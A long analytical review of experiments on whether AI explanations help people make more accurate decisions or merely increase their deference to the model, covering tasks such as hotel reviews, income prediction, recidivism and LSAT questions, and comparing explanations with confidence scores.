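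The best direct evidence for persuasion is that random highlighting raised agreement with the model even though it contained no useful information. Given this result and the agreement rate, deference is the most likely source of most of the heatmap's gain.

The food study shows that the formula can fail. To get from 46% to 74% accuracy with a 75% accurate AI, people would have to replace their own answer with the AI's in about 97% of cases. They would then copy almost all of its mistakes and be right on at most 3% of the plates it got wrong. They were actually right on 48% of those plates when they saw ingredient lists and 63% when they saw photographs of similar plates.

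The unaided figure in this study is shaky because it comes from 18 people who did worse than a coin toss. But even if unaided people were right 65% of the time, randomly swapping their answers for the AI's would leave them right on at most a tenth of the plates the AI got wrong. People given explained advice were therefore doing much more than deferring at random, possibly because they could also judge the food from the photographs and ingredient lists. Without comparable rates for unexplained recommendations, it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to this scrutiny.

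The formula also needs changing for prices and probabilities, because people can move part of the way towards the AI's number instead of swapping answers. Green and Chen describe each estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − I) × unaided estimate + I × model's estimate

Here I is the model's influence, from 0 for someone who ignores the model to 1 for someone who copies it. Blindly averaging a person's guess with the model's can be more accurate than either guess alone. If the person's guess is $200,000 too high and the model's is $100,000 too low, the midpoint is only $50,000 too high. Randomly swapping between two fixed answers cannot outperform both on average. People in the apartment study still did worse than the model, and would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

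### Whether deference counts as a gain

Bansal and colleagues' comparison with the AI alone assumes that someone could let the AI decide, which is often not an option. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts decisions about individuals based solely on automated processing. The rise from 51% to 72.5% in the hotel-review experiment is a large gain over unaided judgment, whatever caused it.

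Fok and Weld, who are otherwise critical of explanations, accept part of this argument. They write that where regulations require human judgment and the AI is more accurate than people, it may be desirable to bring the team's accuracy close to the AI's. Explanations can help because they tend to make people trust the AI's recommendations.

They also define appropriate reliance in a way that supports the argument. The usual definition, which they call outcome-graded, is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate to accept a recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, and to reject it otherwise.

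Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. Choosing the best doctor in the world is not a mistake just because the treatment fails. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information, the AI recommends approving both, and one borrower later defaults. By this standard, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although no one could have told the two apart when the loans were approved.

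Their clearest example is a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI seems obviously sensible, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. If the two err independently on yes-or-no questions, they will disagree about 40,000 times in 100,000 cases, and on average the person will be right in fewer than one of those disagreements.

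The gap was smaller for the hotel reviews, but someone with no other way to tell good predictions from bad should still follow the model every time. If errors are independent, the model is right in about 87% of its disagreements with an unaided person. By that standard, the heatmap group relied on the model too little. They followed it in about 79% of cases and scored 14.5 points lower than they would have by always following it.

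This is a good defence of deference but a weaker defence of explanations. Whether a strategy is sensible depends on what the person has reason to expect, and a heatmap doesn't show whether the model is more accurate than its user. People who saw random highlights relied more on the stronger model, which was the right strategy under the strategy-graded standard, but they had no reason to think it was stronger. They might have followed a poor model just as readily. A statement of the model's measured accuracy gives people a reason to defer, and in Lai and Tan's experiment it produced a slightly higher score than the heatmap did.

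Critics also object that someone who merely follows the AI adds no oversight. Fok and Weld themselves call it "arguably naive" to believe that a person provides any meaningful check once explanations have led them to trust the AI blindly. Bansal and colleagues call the prospect of explanations that simply soothe doctors into compliance "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught". On this view, the purpose of requiring human judgment is to get a second opinion, and an explanation that persuades the person to copy the AI defeats that purpose.

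The objection is persuasive, but people in the hotel-review experiment gave up little useful oversight. For every 100 reviews, the heatmap group corrected about 3 of the model's errors and overruled about 18 of its right answers. If they had overruled the model more often with the same accuracy, they would have made more mistakes.

The food study better shows what oversight could offer. For every 100 plates, people who saw the photographs corrected about 16 of the AI's errors and introduced about as many of their own. Their accuracy was therefore almost the same as the AI's, even though they were clearly checking its answers. Such checking could be valuable if some errors are much more serious than others, but an overall accuracy score would not show that value.

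Green and Chen propose that people using an algorithm should make more accurate predictions than they would without it, and that they should adjust their reliance to how well the algorithm performs. Deferring to a stronger model can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Their results roughly fit this pattern. Almost every form of assistance improved accuracy, but people did not adjust their reliance to the algorithm's performance under any of them.

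They also require people to use the algorithm without bias, but their participants responded to it in racially biased ways in the task about defendants awaiting trial. This is another reason not to judge deference by average accuracy alone, because two groups of defendants can be treated differently if people follow the algorithm's warnings about one group more readily.

The same persuasion makes decisions less accurate when the model is less accurate than the person deferring to it. This can happen on particular cases even when the model is more accurate overall, as the apartment study shows. The model added so much for each bathroom that it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People who had the model's prediction made a larger error on this apartment than people who had no model, and those who could see how the model worked did worse than those who could not. The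 replication produced the same pattern.

Seeing the model's workings may have caused this extra harm by distracting people from the odd number of bathrooms, rather than by persuading them. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note to some people's screens pointing out that such apartments were unusual. With the note, people who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not. In another experiment, people who made their own estimates before seeing the model were better at correcting it when its workings were visible.

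The strategy-graded standard allows for cases like this, since people can base their expectations on the details of the case as well as the model's record. Fok and Weld compare this to a photographer who usually leaves the camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. They point out that a policy based only on past performance can never produce complementary performance, because it leads to the same choice in every case.

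Whether more deference is desirable therefore depends on how accurate the person and the model are on the cases that arise. In the hotel-review experiment, the model's accuracy would have had to fall from 87% to about 51% before following it did harm. For an expert who is right 85% of the time, a fall of a few points could be enough to make following it harmful. Accuracy can change when an organisation starts using a model on new kinds of cases, and staff cannot notice the change from explanations that are equally persuasive before and after it, so the organisation would have to keep measuring the accuracy of both the model and its staff.

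## What happened when human and AI accuracy were matched

Zhang and colleagues tried to narrow the accuracy gap they had criticised in the hotel-review experiment. They asked crowdworkers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status. Their model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test cases, so they had to help the people and handicap it.

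To help participants, the researchers added a column showing how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The figure for executives and managers, for example, was five. Participants also practised on 20 profiles, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. In the main task they earned five cents for each correct decision and lost two cents for each wrong one.

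Zhang and colleagues lowered the AI's accuracy to 75% by picking more low-confidence cases. They split the model's confidence scores, which ranged from 50% to 100%, into five equal bands and gave each participant eight profiles from each band. Unaided participants were right 65% of the time, so accuracy was only partly matched, and someone who deferred at random could still gain up to ten percentage points.

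### Confidence scores and charts in the income task

The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. They made a prediction, saw some information from the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people.

Seeing the model's confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in it. When its confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score switched to its answer much more often than people who did not. When its confidence was lower, the score made little difference. People who saw no scores switched about equally often however confident the model was. The pattern was the same when Zhang and colleagues hid the AI's prediction, so that people who handed over the decision did so without knowing its answer.

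Better calibration did not make the final decisions more accurate. When the model was confident, people had usually given the same answer already, so there were few disagreements. When it was unsure, people had good reason to doubt it, but they found the same profiles hard. The AI was more accurate than the participants in all five confidence bands, so there was no band where people would have done better by always keeping their own answers than by always taking the AI's.

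Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling participants that only they had this information. This did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI. The second model was 83% accurate, almost as accurate as the first, so knowing marital status gave people little to add.

The second experiment replaced the confidence score with an explanation. For each prediction, a bar chart showed how far each fact had moved the prediction towards a high or a low income. Zhang and colleagues calculated the bars with the Shapley method, which assigns each fact a share of the prediction.

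The charts improved neither calibration nor accuracy. People who saw them switched to the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, as did people who saw only the prediction. People with charts could have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means the prediction could easily have gone the other way. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people without training in machine learning instead checked whether the longest bars looked sensible. Marital status often had the longest bar, and it seems a reasonable basis for predicting a high income whether the model's confidence is high or low.

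Zhang and colleagues compared the nine people who saw these charts with two groups of nine from the first experiment. Even if all the participants were equally skilled, with 40 decisions per person the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy only if the change was at least about nine percentage points. The result is a reason to doubt that charts like these help, but the experiment could not have ruled out a benefit of five points.

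### How Bansal and colleagues matched people with the AI

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which human and AI accuracy were more closely matched. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks and assigned about 100 people to each condition. In the first two tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and Amazon book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

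The researchers first measured how well 150 other crowdworkers did without help, 50 on each task. For each of the two review tasks, they then chose 50 reviews, of which the AI, a language model trained to classify reviews, had classified 42 correctly. They kept only reviews with a clear right answer and made the AI's error rate the same for positive and negative reviews. For the third task, they took 20 questions from a test-preparation book, and a similar model answered 13 correctly.

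| Task | AI's right and wrong answers | AI's accuracy | Unaided people in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 42 and 8 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 42 and 8 | 84% | 85% |
| Admission questions | 13 and 7 | 65% | 67% |

Human and AI accuracy were matched less closely in the main experiment because the new participants did not perform exactly like those in the pilot. Unaided people judged about 82% of the beer reviews correctly and, according to *Beyond AI advice*, which reanalysed the data, 88% of the book reviews. The published gain from AI advice and the scale of the results chart imply that they answered between about 54% and 62% of the admission questions correctly.

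The AI was therefore two points more accurate than the participants on beer reviews, four points less accurate on book reviews, and between 3 and 11 points more accurate on admission questions. By the deference formula, random swapping could add at most two points to accuracy on beer reviews and would lower accuracy on book reviews.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make blind agreement with the AI unprofitable. People judging reviews earned five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus of 50 cents for more than 90% accuracy or a dollar for more than 95%. Anyone who copied the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The scheme for admission questions was weaker because it paid bonuses at 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, and copying the AI was enough to earn the first two.

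Participants learned whether they were right after every item, so they could adjust how much they relied on the AI. They also had to pass a short test before they started. About 84% passed both this test and later quality checks for the reviews, but only 35% did for the admission questions, where Bansal and colleagues had seen more cheating in their pilots.

### The explanations

In each task, one group worked without the AI. Every other group saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and most also saw an explanation:

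- One group saw only the recommendation and the confidence score.
- Another also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI towards that answer.
- A third group saw explanations of the AI's top two answers. In a review, one colour marked the evidence that it was positive and another the evidence that it was negative.
- A fourth group saw adaptive explanations, which covered only the top answer when the AI was confident and the top two when it was less so.
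- For reviews, a fifth group saw adaptive explanations that a person had written.

One of the researchers made what the paper calls the "expert" explanations for reviews by choosing a short, convincing phrase for each side. The explanations for admission questions were all human-made too, because Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that worked well enough. They shortened the preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences. The book did not explain the other options, so they wrote an argument in the same style for each. As a result, when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a fluent argument for it.

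Both additions came from the pilot study on beer reviews. In the pilot, explaining the top answer made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and explaining both answers reduced this effect. Participants also complained that some highlights made no sense. If poor explanations were the problem, human-made ones should have worked better.

Bansal and colleagues compared the explanations with a confidence score instead of a recommendation alone because most models can produce such a score and it is usually informative. This is a harder test for explanations than Lai and Tan's, in which people without an explanation saw only the predicted label. Bansal and colleagues' experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations would have improved on a recommendation alone.

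### Accuracy with and without explanations

Every group that had the AI's help achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. The same help raised people's accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on admission questions. Random deference could have added at most two of the seven points gained on beer reviews, so most of that gain must have come from people using the advice selectively.

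No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer were right 88% of the time, one point less than people who saw only the score (p = 0.24). The differences on book reviews (p = 0.22) and admission questions (p = 0.64) were not significant either. Explaining two answers did no better than explaining one. Replacing the AI's adaptive explanations with human-made ones did not significantly improve accuracy on either set of reviews.

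Zhang and colleagues may have found no significant effect from their charts because their experiment was too small. This experiment was more informative. For beer reviews, we can use the published averages and the spread of individual scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explaining the top answer, which runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 0.6. A benefit as large as the 6 points that Buçinca and colleagues measured in their food study would have been easy to detect.

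There was also room to improve. If people's errors on beer reviews had been independent of the AI's, someone who always chose the correct answer when either the person or the AI had it would have been right about 97% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the best groups.

Everyone in a task judged the same items, so the interval does not account for the choice of reviews. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven in the admission questions. Explanations might have done somewhat better or worse at helping people catch a different set of mistakes.

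### Gains on right recommendations, losses on wrong ones

The overall scores were similar because the explanations had opposite effects on different items. On beer reviews and admission questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

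The two effects can cancel even when one is much larger. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 points on the 42 reviews where the AI was right, which adds 0.84 correct answers on average. If it also lowers their accuracy by 10.5 points on the 8 where the AI was wrong, they lose the same 0.84, and their overall accuracy does not change. For the admission questions, where the AI was right 13 times and wrong 7 times, a loss of only 3.7 points on the wrong recommendations would cancel a 2-point gain on the right ones.

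The AI was 84% accurate on the beer reviews, and Lai and Tan's classifier was 87% accurate on the hotel reviews, so wrong recommendations were about equally rare in both experiments. But people did better without help on the beer reviews. They got most of them right, so they already agreed with most of the AI's right answers and could gain little accuracy by agreeing more. They could also catch many of its mistakes, so they had more to lose if they stopped looking for them. In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the AI's predicted label still rejected about a third of the right predictions, so persuading them to agree more could improve their accuracy much more.

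The evidence that explanations persuaded people is weaker than the evidence that they failed to improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reported no significance tests for the results split by whether the AI was right. *Beyond AI advice* later used their review data to estimate how well people told right advice from wrong and, separately, how readily they accepted advice of either kind. Across Bansal's data, the hotel reviews, and a study of skin cancer diagnosis, it reports no clear pattern of explanations increasing either.

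### The exception on book reviews

With book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence score. Each person saw eight wrong recommendations, so the difference was less than half a review per person and may have been due to chance.

One possible explanation, according to Bansal and colleagues, is that participants learned to distrust the AI, and that this distrust outweighed the persuasive effect of the explanations. Most people could correctly judge most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Because participants found out the right answer after each review, they would have seen the AI make mistakes that looked obvious to them. One participant described taking the AI's advice for a few rounds, getting two answers wrong, and then reading every review carefully.

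The AI's advice was also less useful for book reviews, because they included few items that people often got wrong and the AI got right. The beer reviews and admission questions included more of these items, so participants could learn that the advice was useful. One person judging beer reviews got several wrong alone and then decided to follow the AI every time.

In their discussion, Bansal and colleagues add that the AI's errors were more strongly correlated with people's errors on book reviews than on the other tasks. This is compatible with the claim that people found the AI's mistakes easy. Suppose that unaided people were right on 91% of the reviews that the AI got right and 72% of those it got wrong. They would average 88%, as they did in the experiment. They would correctly judge most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, but would be about three times as likely to err on those as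 on the rest.

This account could explain why explanations did no harm on book reviews, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks also differed in difficulty and number of options. A direct test would use a single task and vary only how obvious the AI's mistakes are.

### What participants did with the advice

After the task, participants described how they had used the AI's information. Bansal's doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), gives the full counts for a sample of about 400 answers.

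| How people described using the AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly followed it | 6% |
| Looked at its answer first, then at the item | 47% |
| Decided first, then checked its answer | 25% |
| Mostly ignored it | 22% |

People's accounts of their own behaviour can be unreliable, but these fit the other results. For book reviews, where the AI's advice helped least, 30% of people said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for admission questions.

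Among people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 17 people, or 5%, said they used them to judge whether the AI's reasoning was sound. The highlights helped people skim the review, according to 29 participants. Skimming may save time, which Bansal and colleagues did not set out to measure, but it can also make people miss evidence against the AI. For example, if the AI wrongly labels a beer review positive and highlights its opening praise, a person who reads only the highlights could miss the complaint at the end and agree with the AI.

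Confidence scores gave people a simpler way to decide when to trust the AI. Of the 90 people who mentioned the scores, 24 said they were more sceptical below a certain cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. Fifty-four people said they took the AI's answer when they could not decide for themselves.

A rule like this could produce the whole gain on beer reviews. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident. If people had copied its answers on those 25 and judged the other 25 alone with their usual accuracy of 82%, they would have got 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. The group that saw only the recommendation and confidence score also got 89%. The calculation is optimistic, since people probably did worse than usual on the reviews where the AI was less confident.

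Later work supports the idea that informative confidence scores can produce complementary performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the separation was better, people using the AI were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided performance. An increase of 0.1 in AUC, which measures the separation, was associated with a margin about 2 points larger over whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI.

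Participants nevertheless liked explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-made adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. The gap was slightly larger on the other two tasks. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the adaptive explanations, even though they did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

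*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a similar mismatch in its staged experiment. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Judging from the published statistics, only about 27 people took part. The AI was also much more accurate than they were, so the experiment provides evidence about confidence but isn't another matched test.

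### Why adaptive explanations changed agreement but not accuracy

Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive explanations to make people more careful when the AI was likely to be wrong. People saw an explanation of only the top answer when the AI's confidence was above its median, which was about 89% for both sets of reviews, and the evidence for both answers when it was below.

For one book review, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence, which was below the cut-off. The human-made explanation highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and the most negative sentence in the colour of the other button. A reader could easily have stopped after the first highlight.

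As intended, when the AI's confidence was low, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who saw only the top answer explained. But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw a confidence score alone (p = 0.31 for beer reviews, 0.28 for book reviews and 0.87 for admission questions).

The number of mistakes in each half helps to explain why.

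| AI's confidence | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 24 | 1 |
| Below the cut-off | 18 | 7 |

Even when the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 of 25 reviews (72%). If the second explanation made people reject right and wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often, they would correct 0.7 mistakes and introduce 1.8 new ones on average. For accuracy to stay the same, the rejection rate would have to rise about 2.6 times as much for wrong recommendations as for right ones. Seeing arguments for both answers may have made people doubt the AI, but they still had to work out which answer was correct.

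This is even harder with admission questions, because after someone rejects a wrong answer, two of the three remaining options are also wrong. Bansal and colleagues noted that people who disagreed with the AI needed to solve the problem correctly, and that it was unclear whether the explanations helped them do so.

Above the cut-off, people had to find one mistake among 25 high-confidence AI recommendations. Adaptive explanations did not help, because they showed only the case for the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues suggested that an AI could sometimes argue against an answer even when it agrees with the person.

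They also suspected that timing mattered. In their review tasks, the recommendation and highlights were visible from the start, so people could hardly form their own opinion first. For the admission questions, they put the AI's information in a separate panel to encourage people to try the question themselves, and more people used it to check an answer they had already reached than in the review tasks. Explanations still did not improve accuracy, but the panel was a mild measure because people could look at it at any time.

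### Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment

Around the same time, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on two tasks where the AI was more accurate than people by different amounts. Human and AI accuracy were fairly close on one task, although the study was not designed to match them. In that task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had analysed in its investigation of COMPAS. Unaided people were right 63.7% of the time and the AI about 69%. In the other task, people predicted incomes from census data, and the AI was right about 84% of the time.

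The experiment had 300 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of six groups. For each of the two tasks, one group worked without AI help, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts about a person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

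On the income task, the AI's predictions significantly improved accuracy. People who also saw explanations were again more accurate than unaided people, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw predictions alone (p = 0.28).

On the reoffending task, neither predictions nor explanations made a significant difference. This is consistent with the deference formula, by which even people who copied every AI answer would have gained only about 5.5 points, and people who replaced their own answer with the AI's in a random three cases out of ten would have gained less than 2. Unaided participants' scores varied so much that, with 50 people per group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of less than about 5 points, so it is weaker evidence against a small benefit than Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

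Alufaisan and colleagues found that the best predictor of a person's accuracy was the accuracy of the AI they worked with. Each participant saw a different random selection of cases, so the AI happened to be more accurate for some people than for others. For each extra point of AI accuracy, participants' accuracy was about 0.7 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for AI accuracy, seeing explanations made no significant difference to how accurate participants were.

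This relationship may be weaker evidence that people followed the AI than it seems, because cases the AI gets right are often easier for people too. A participant with an easy selection would do well even without advice. Comparing each unaided participant's score with the AI's accuracy on the same random selection of cases could have tested this. If those scores also rose with the AI's accuracy, easier cases would explain some of the relationship. Alufaisan and colleagues left the unaided group out of the analysis because its members had seen no AI predictions.

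Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases. Thirteen of them were in the reoffending task, where the gap between human and AI accuracy was smaller, and ten of those 13 had seen no explanation. These numbers are too small to show that explanations made people worse at beating the AI, but there is no sign that explanations helped.

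Explanations did not improve accuracy in either experiment. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people follow the AI more often, but Alufaisan and colleagues found no evidence of this. Participants in the Alufaisan study agreed with the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change that gap either. The findings on whether people followed the AI may differ because a rule listing a defendant's age and previous offences is less convincing than a written argument or highlighted praise in a review.

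In the published version of their paper, Alufaisan and colleagues tried to explain why their results differed from two earlier studies, on hotel reviews and plates of food, in which explanations had helped. They suggested that explanations may improve decisions only when the material is highly intuitive. That could apply to photographs of food, but it describes the hotel reviews poorly, because unaided people could barely tell real reviews from fakes. It also fits badly with the beer reviews, where people could easily understand both the text and the highlights but still did no better with explanations.

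## Whether matched accuracy is a fair test of explanations

When a person and an AI are equally accurate, random deference cannot raise the team's score. But to match their accuracy, the critics had to choose tasks that crowdworkers could do well and pick the test items. In the largest experiment, they also compared explanations against a confidence score rather than against a bare recommendation. Any of these choices could have hidden a benefit that explanations have in other settings.

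### Tasks that people can already do

In two of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, which most could do well on their own. Liu and colleagues argue that helping people with such tasks may be quite different from helping them with the decisions where they need it most.

Their objection builds on Lai and colleagues' 2020 distinction between *emulating* tasks, where people define the right answer, and *discovering* tasks, where events outside anyone's judgment determine it. Judging a review's sentiment resembles emulation because the AI copies the human skill of understanding a review, although the right answer depends on the reviewer's own opinion.

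The distinction matters because people can learn different things from explanations in the two kinds of task. Someone judging a beer review already knows that "delicious" is praise and learns little from seeing it highlighted, but someone looking for fake hotel reviews could learn more from a highlight on "Chicago". In a 2025 reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that all three kinds of explanation they examined reliably improved decisions about hotel reviews, which fits with how poorly people could spot the fake ones without explanations.

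*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed experiments on assisted decisions and found that most used discovering tasks, because people have more to gain from an AI's help on them. It warned that results from emulating tasks may not apply to discovering tasks.

However, an explanation that contains something new is also harder to judge, because people may not be able to tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people use a model that predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. The model linked a violent charge to compliance, which one participant thought was backwards. The pattern may be real, since people might restrain themselves when another offence would have dire consequences. But participants found such patterns hard to understand, and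 they tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuitions.

Explanations also showed no clear benefit in the few discovering tasks with a narrower accuracy gap, which are Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task and Zhang and colleagues' income task. However, both experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

The law school admission questions also count against the objection. Liu and colleagues class question answering as emulation, but unaided people got only about 58% of these questions right. A good argument could have helped them a lot, yet explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

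### How small the gap has to be

Liu and colleagues also point out that nobody has defined how close human and AI accuracy must be to count as comparable. The size of the gap alone does not predict whether a team will outperform both the person and the AI. On the admission questions, the AI was about seven points more accurate than unaided people, and the teams outperformed both. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, teams did not outperform both when the gap was similar, or even when it was less than one point.

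If matching is meant to rule out deference, the accuracy gap that researchers can tolerate depends on the size of the benefit they are looking for. By the deference formula, if the model is seven points more accurate than people, an explanation that makes them switch to the model's answer in another 30% of cases, chosen at random, adds 2.1 points (0.3 × 7). That is small compared with the 10.6 points that the heatmap added in Lai and Tan's experiment, but it could account for all of a two-point benefit.

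### Cases unlike the training data

Zhang et al. and Bansal et al. both narrowed the gap between human and AI accuracy by choosing which cases to show, but courts and hospitals cannot choose their cases this way. Choosing cases can also change how easy the AI's mistakes are to catch, since the AI may make very different mistakes on two sets of reviews even if it is equally accurate on both.

Bansal and colleagues argue that matched accuracy is worth simulating because organisations have a strong incentive to use human-AI teams when the two partners are about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues looked for a more natural way to match accuracy. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test cases, so the test cases resemble the training cases and the AI performs at its best. In practice, an AI may encounter kinds of cases that were missing from its training data, and its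 accuracy can then fall sharply. Liu and colleagues therefore tested people on cases that were familiar to the AI (in-distribution) and cases that were unfamiliar to it (out-of-distribution).

They used three datasets:

- The pretrial data covered 40,551 US defendants. The task was to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court. The model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over.
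- The reoffending data covered 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS dataset. The task was to predict whether they would reoffend within two years, and the model learned only from those aged 26 or over.
- The profession data contained 205,360 online biographies. The task was to choose among five professions, such as surgeon and physician, and the model learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters.

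Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, with 216 in each of six groups. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the AI, and the other five practised with its predictions and explanations. Three of those five groups also saw the predictions and explanations during the test.

| Test cases | People alone | AI alone | Groups' accuracy compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
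| Pretrial, 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% | Lower in all six |
| Pretrial, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% | Not significantly higher in any |
| Reoffending, 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% | Lower in all six |
| Reoffending, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% | Not significantly higher in any |
| Professions, longer biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | Lower in all six |
| Professions, shorter biographies | 68.4% | 76.6% | Lower in all six |

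Liu and colleagues report team accuracy as the difference from the AI's accuracy on the same cases. For younger defendants in the pretrial task, four groups of participants scored slightly above the AI, but two of those groups had no AI help during the test. The largest gain came from people who had practised with interactive explanations and then worked alone.

Seeing the AI's predictions during the test improved accuracy only in the profession task. In the two tasks about defendants, the six groups did not differ significantly on either familiar or unfamiliar cases. Deference could produce this pattern. If people took the AI's answer in a random 30% of cases, they would gain about six points on the longer biographies, only about two on the older defendants, and almost none on the younger ones.

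For older defendants, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about as often as with its right ones. For younger defendants, they agreed with wrong predictions less often in all six groups of the pretrial task and three groups of the reoffending task. In the profession task, people agreed with right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, and the difference reached 30 to 40 points in some groups for shorter biographies. They accepted about as many wrong predictions for shorter biographies as for longer ones.

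Liu and colleagues suggest that people are better at detecting the AI's mistakes about younger defendants. But agreement with wrong predictions also fell among people who never saw the predictions, so at least part of the change came from less overlap between people's own errors and the AI's. In the pretrial task, people who saw the predictions for younger defendants agreed with significantly more of the wrong ones than unaided people did.

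Narrowing the gap this way is more realistic than picking individual items, but it still involves selection, because Liu and colleagues chose the age and length cut-offs that weakened the AI most. The younger defendants were also harder for people to judge, so both people and the AI were right only about 55% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. At that level, the perfect chooser's score overstates the room for improvement. Two people answering by coin toss would have a ceiling of 75%, because at least one of them would be right that often, but nobody could know which one to follow.

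The experiment also cannot show whether explanations add anything to predictions, because no group saw predictions alone. It compared two kinds of explanation. Static explanations coloured the facts or words that mattered most to the prediction. Interactive ones also let people edit the input, for example by changing a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

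Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, although more people found the AI's help useful in the two tasks about defendants. The median session took 12 minutes with interactive explanations and 7 without. In the reoffending task, people who used them were more likely to name race and sex among the factors that most influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues warn that the tool may reinforce people's biases, though they note that race does correlate with the outcome in these data. One pilot participant said they knew how the tool worked but not what to do with it.

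### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Lai and Tan compared explanations with a bare recommendation, and so did Buçinca and colleagues in their food study. Bansal and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap between people and the model, and also gave the comparison group a confidence score. Explanations brought no significant benefit in their study, and either change could have been the reason.

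| | Compared with a bare recommendation | Compared with a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| **Wider gap** | Hotel reviews: +10.6 points; food: +6 points; Alufaisan and colleagues' income task: no significant gain | No experiment described so far |
| **Narrower gap** | Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task: no significant gain; Zhang and colleagues' income task: no significant gain | Bansal and colleagues' three tasks: no significant gain |

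A confidence score and an explanation may alert people to the same mistakes. Suppose people are right 85% of the time when they see only a recommendation, and 89% when they also see a confidence score, an explanation, or both. An experiment that gave everyone the score would find no benefit from explanations, even though adding an explanation without the score raises accuracy by four points.

Bansal and colleagues also adjusted their review model's confidence scores before showing them to people, using separate data to make the scores better reflect how often the model was right. The original scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, a common problem with neural networks. Explanations might add more in a system that shows unadjusted scores or none at all.

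The baseline is still reasonable for a developer who already has good confidence scores and wants to know whether explanations are worth adding. The explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested brought no detectable gain in accuracy on the tasks they studied.

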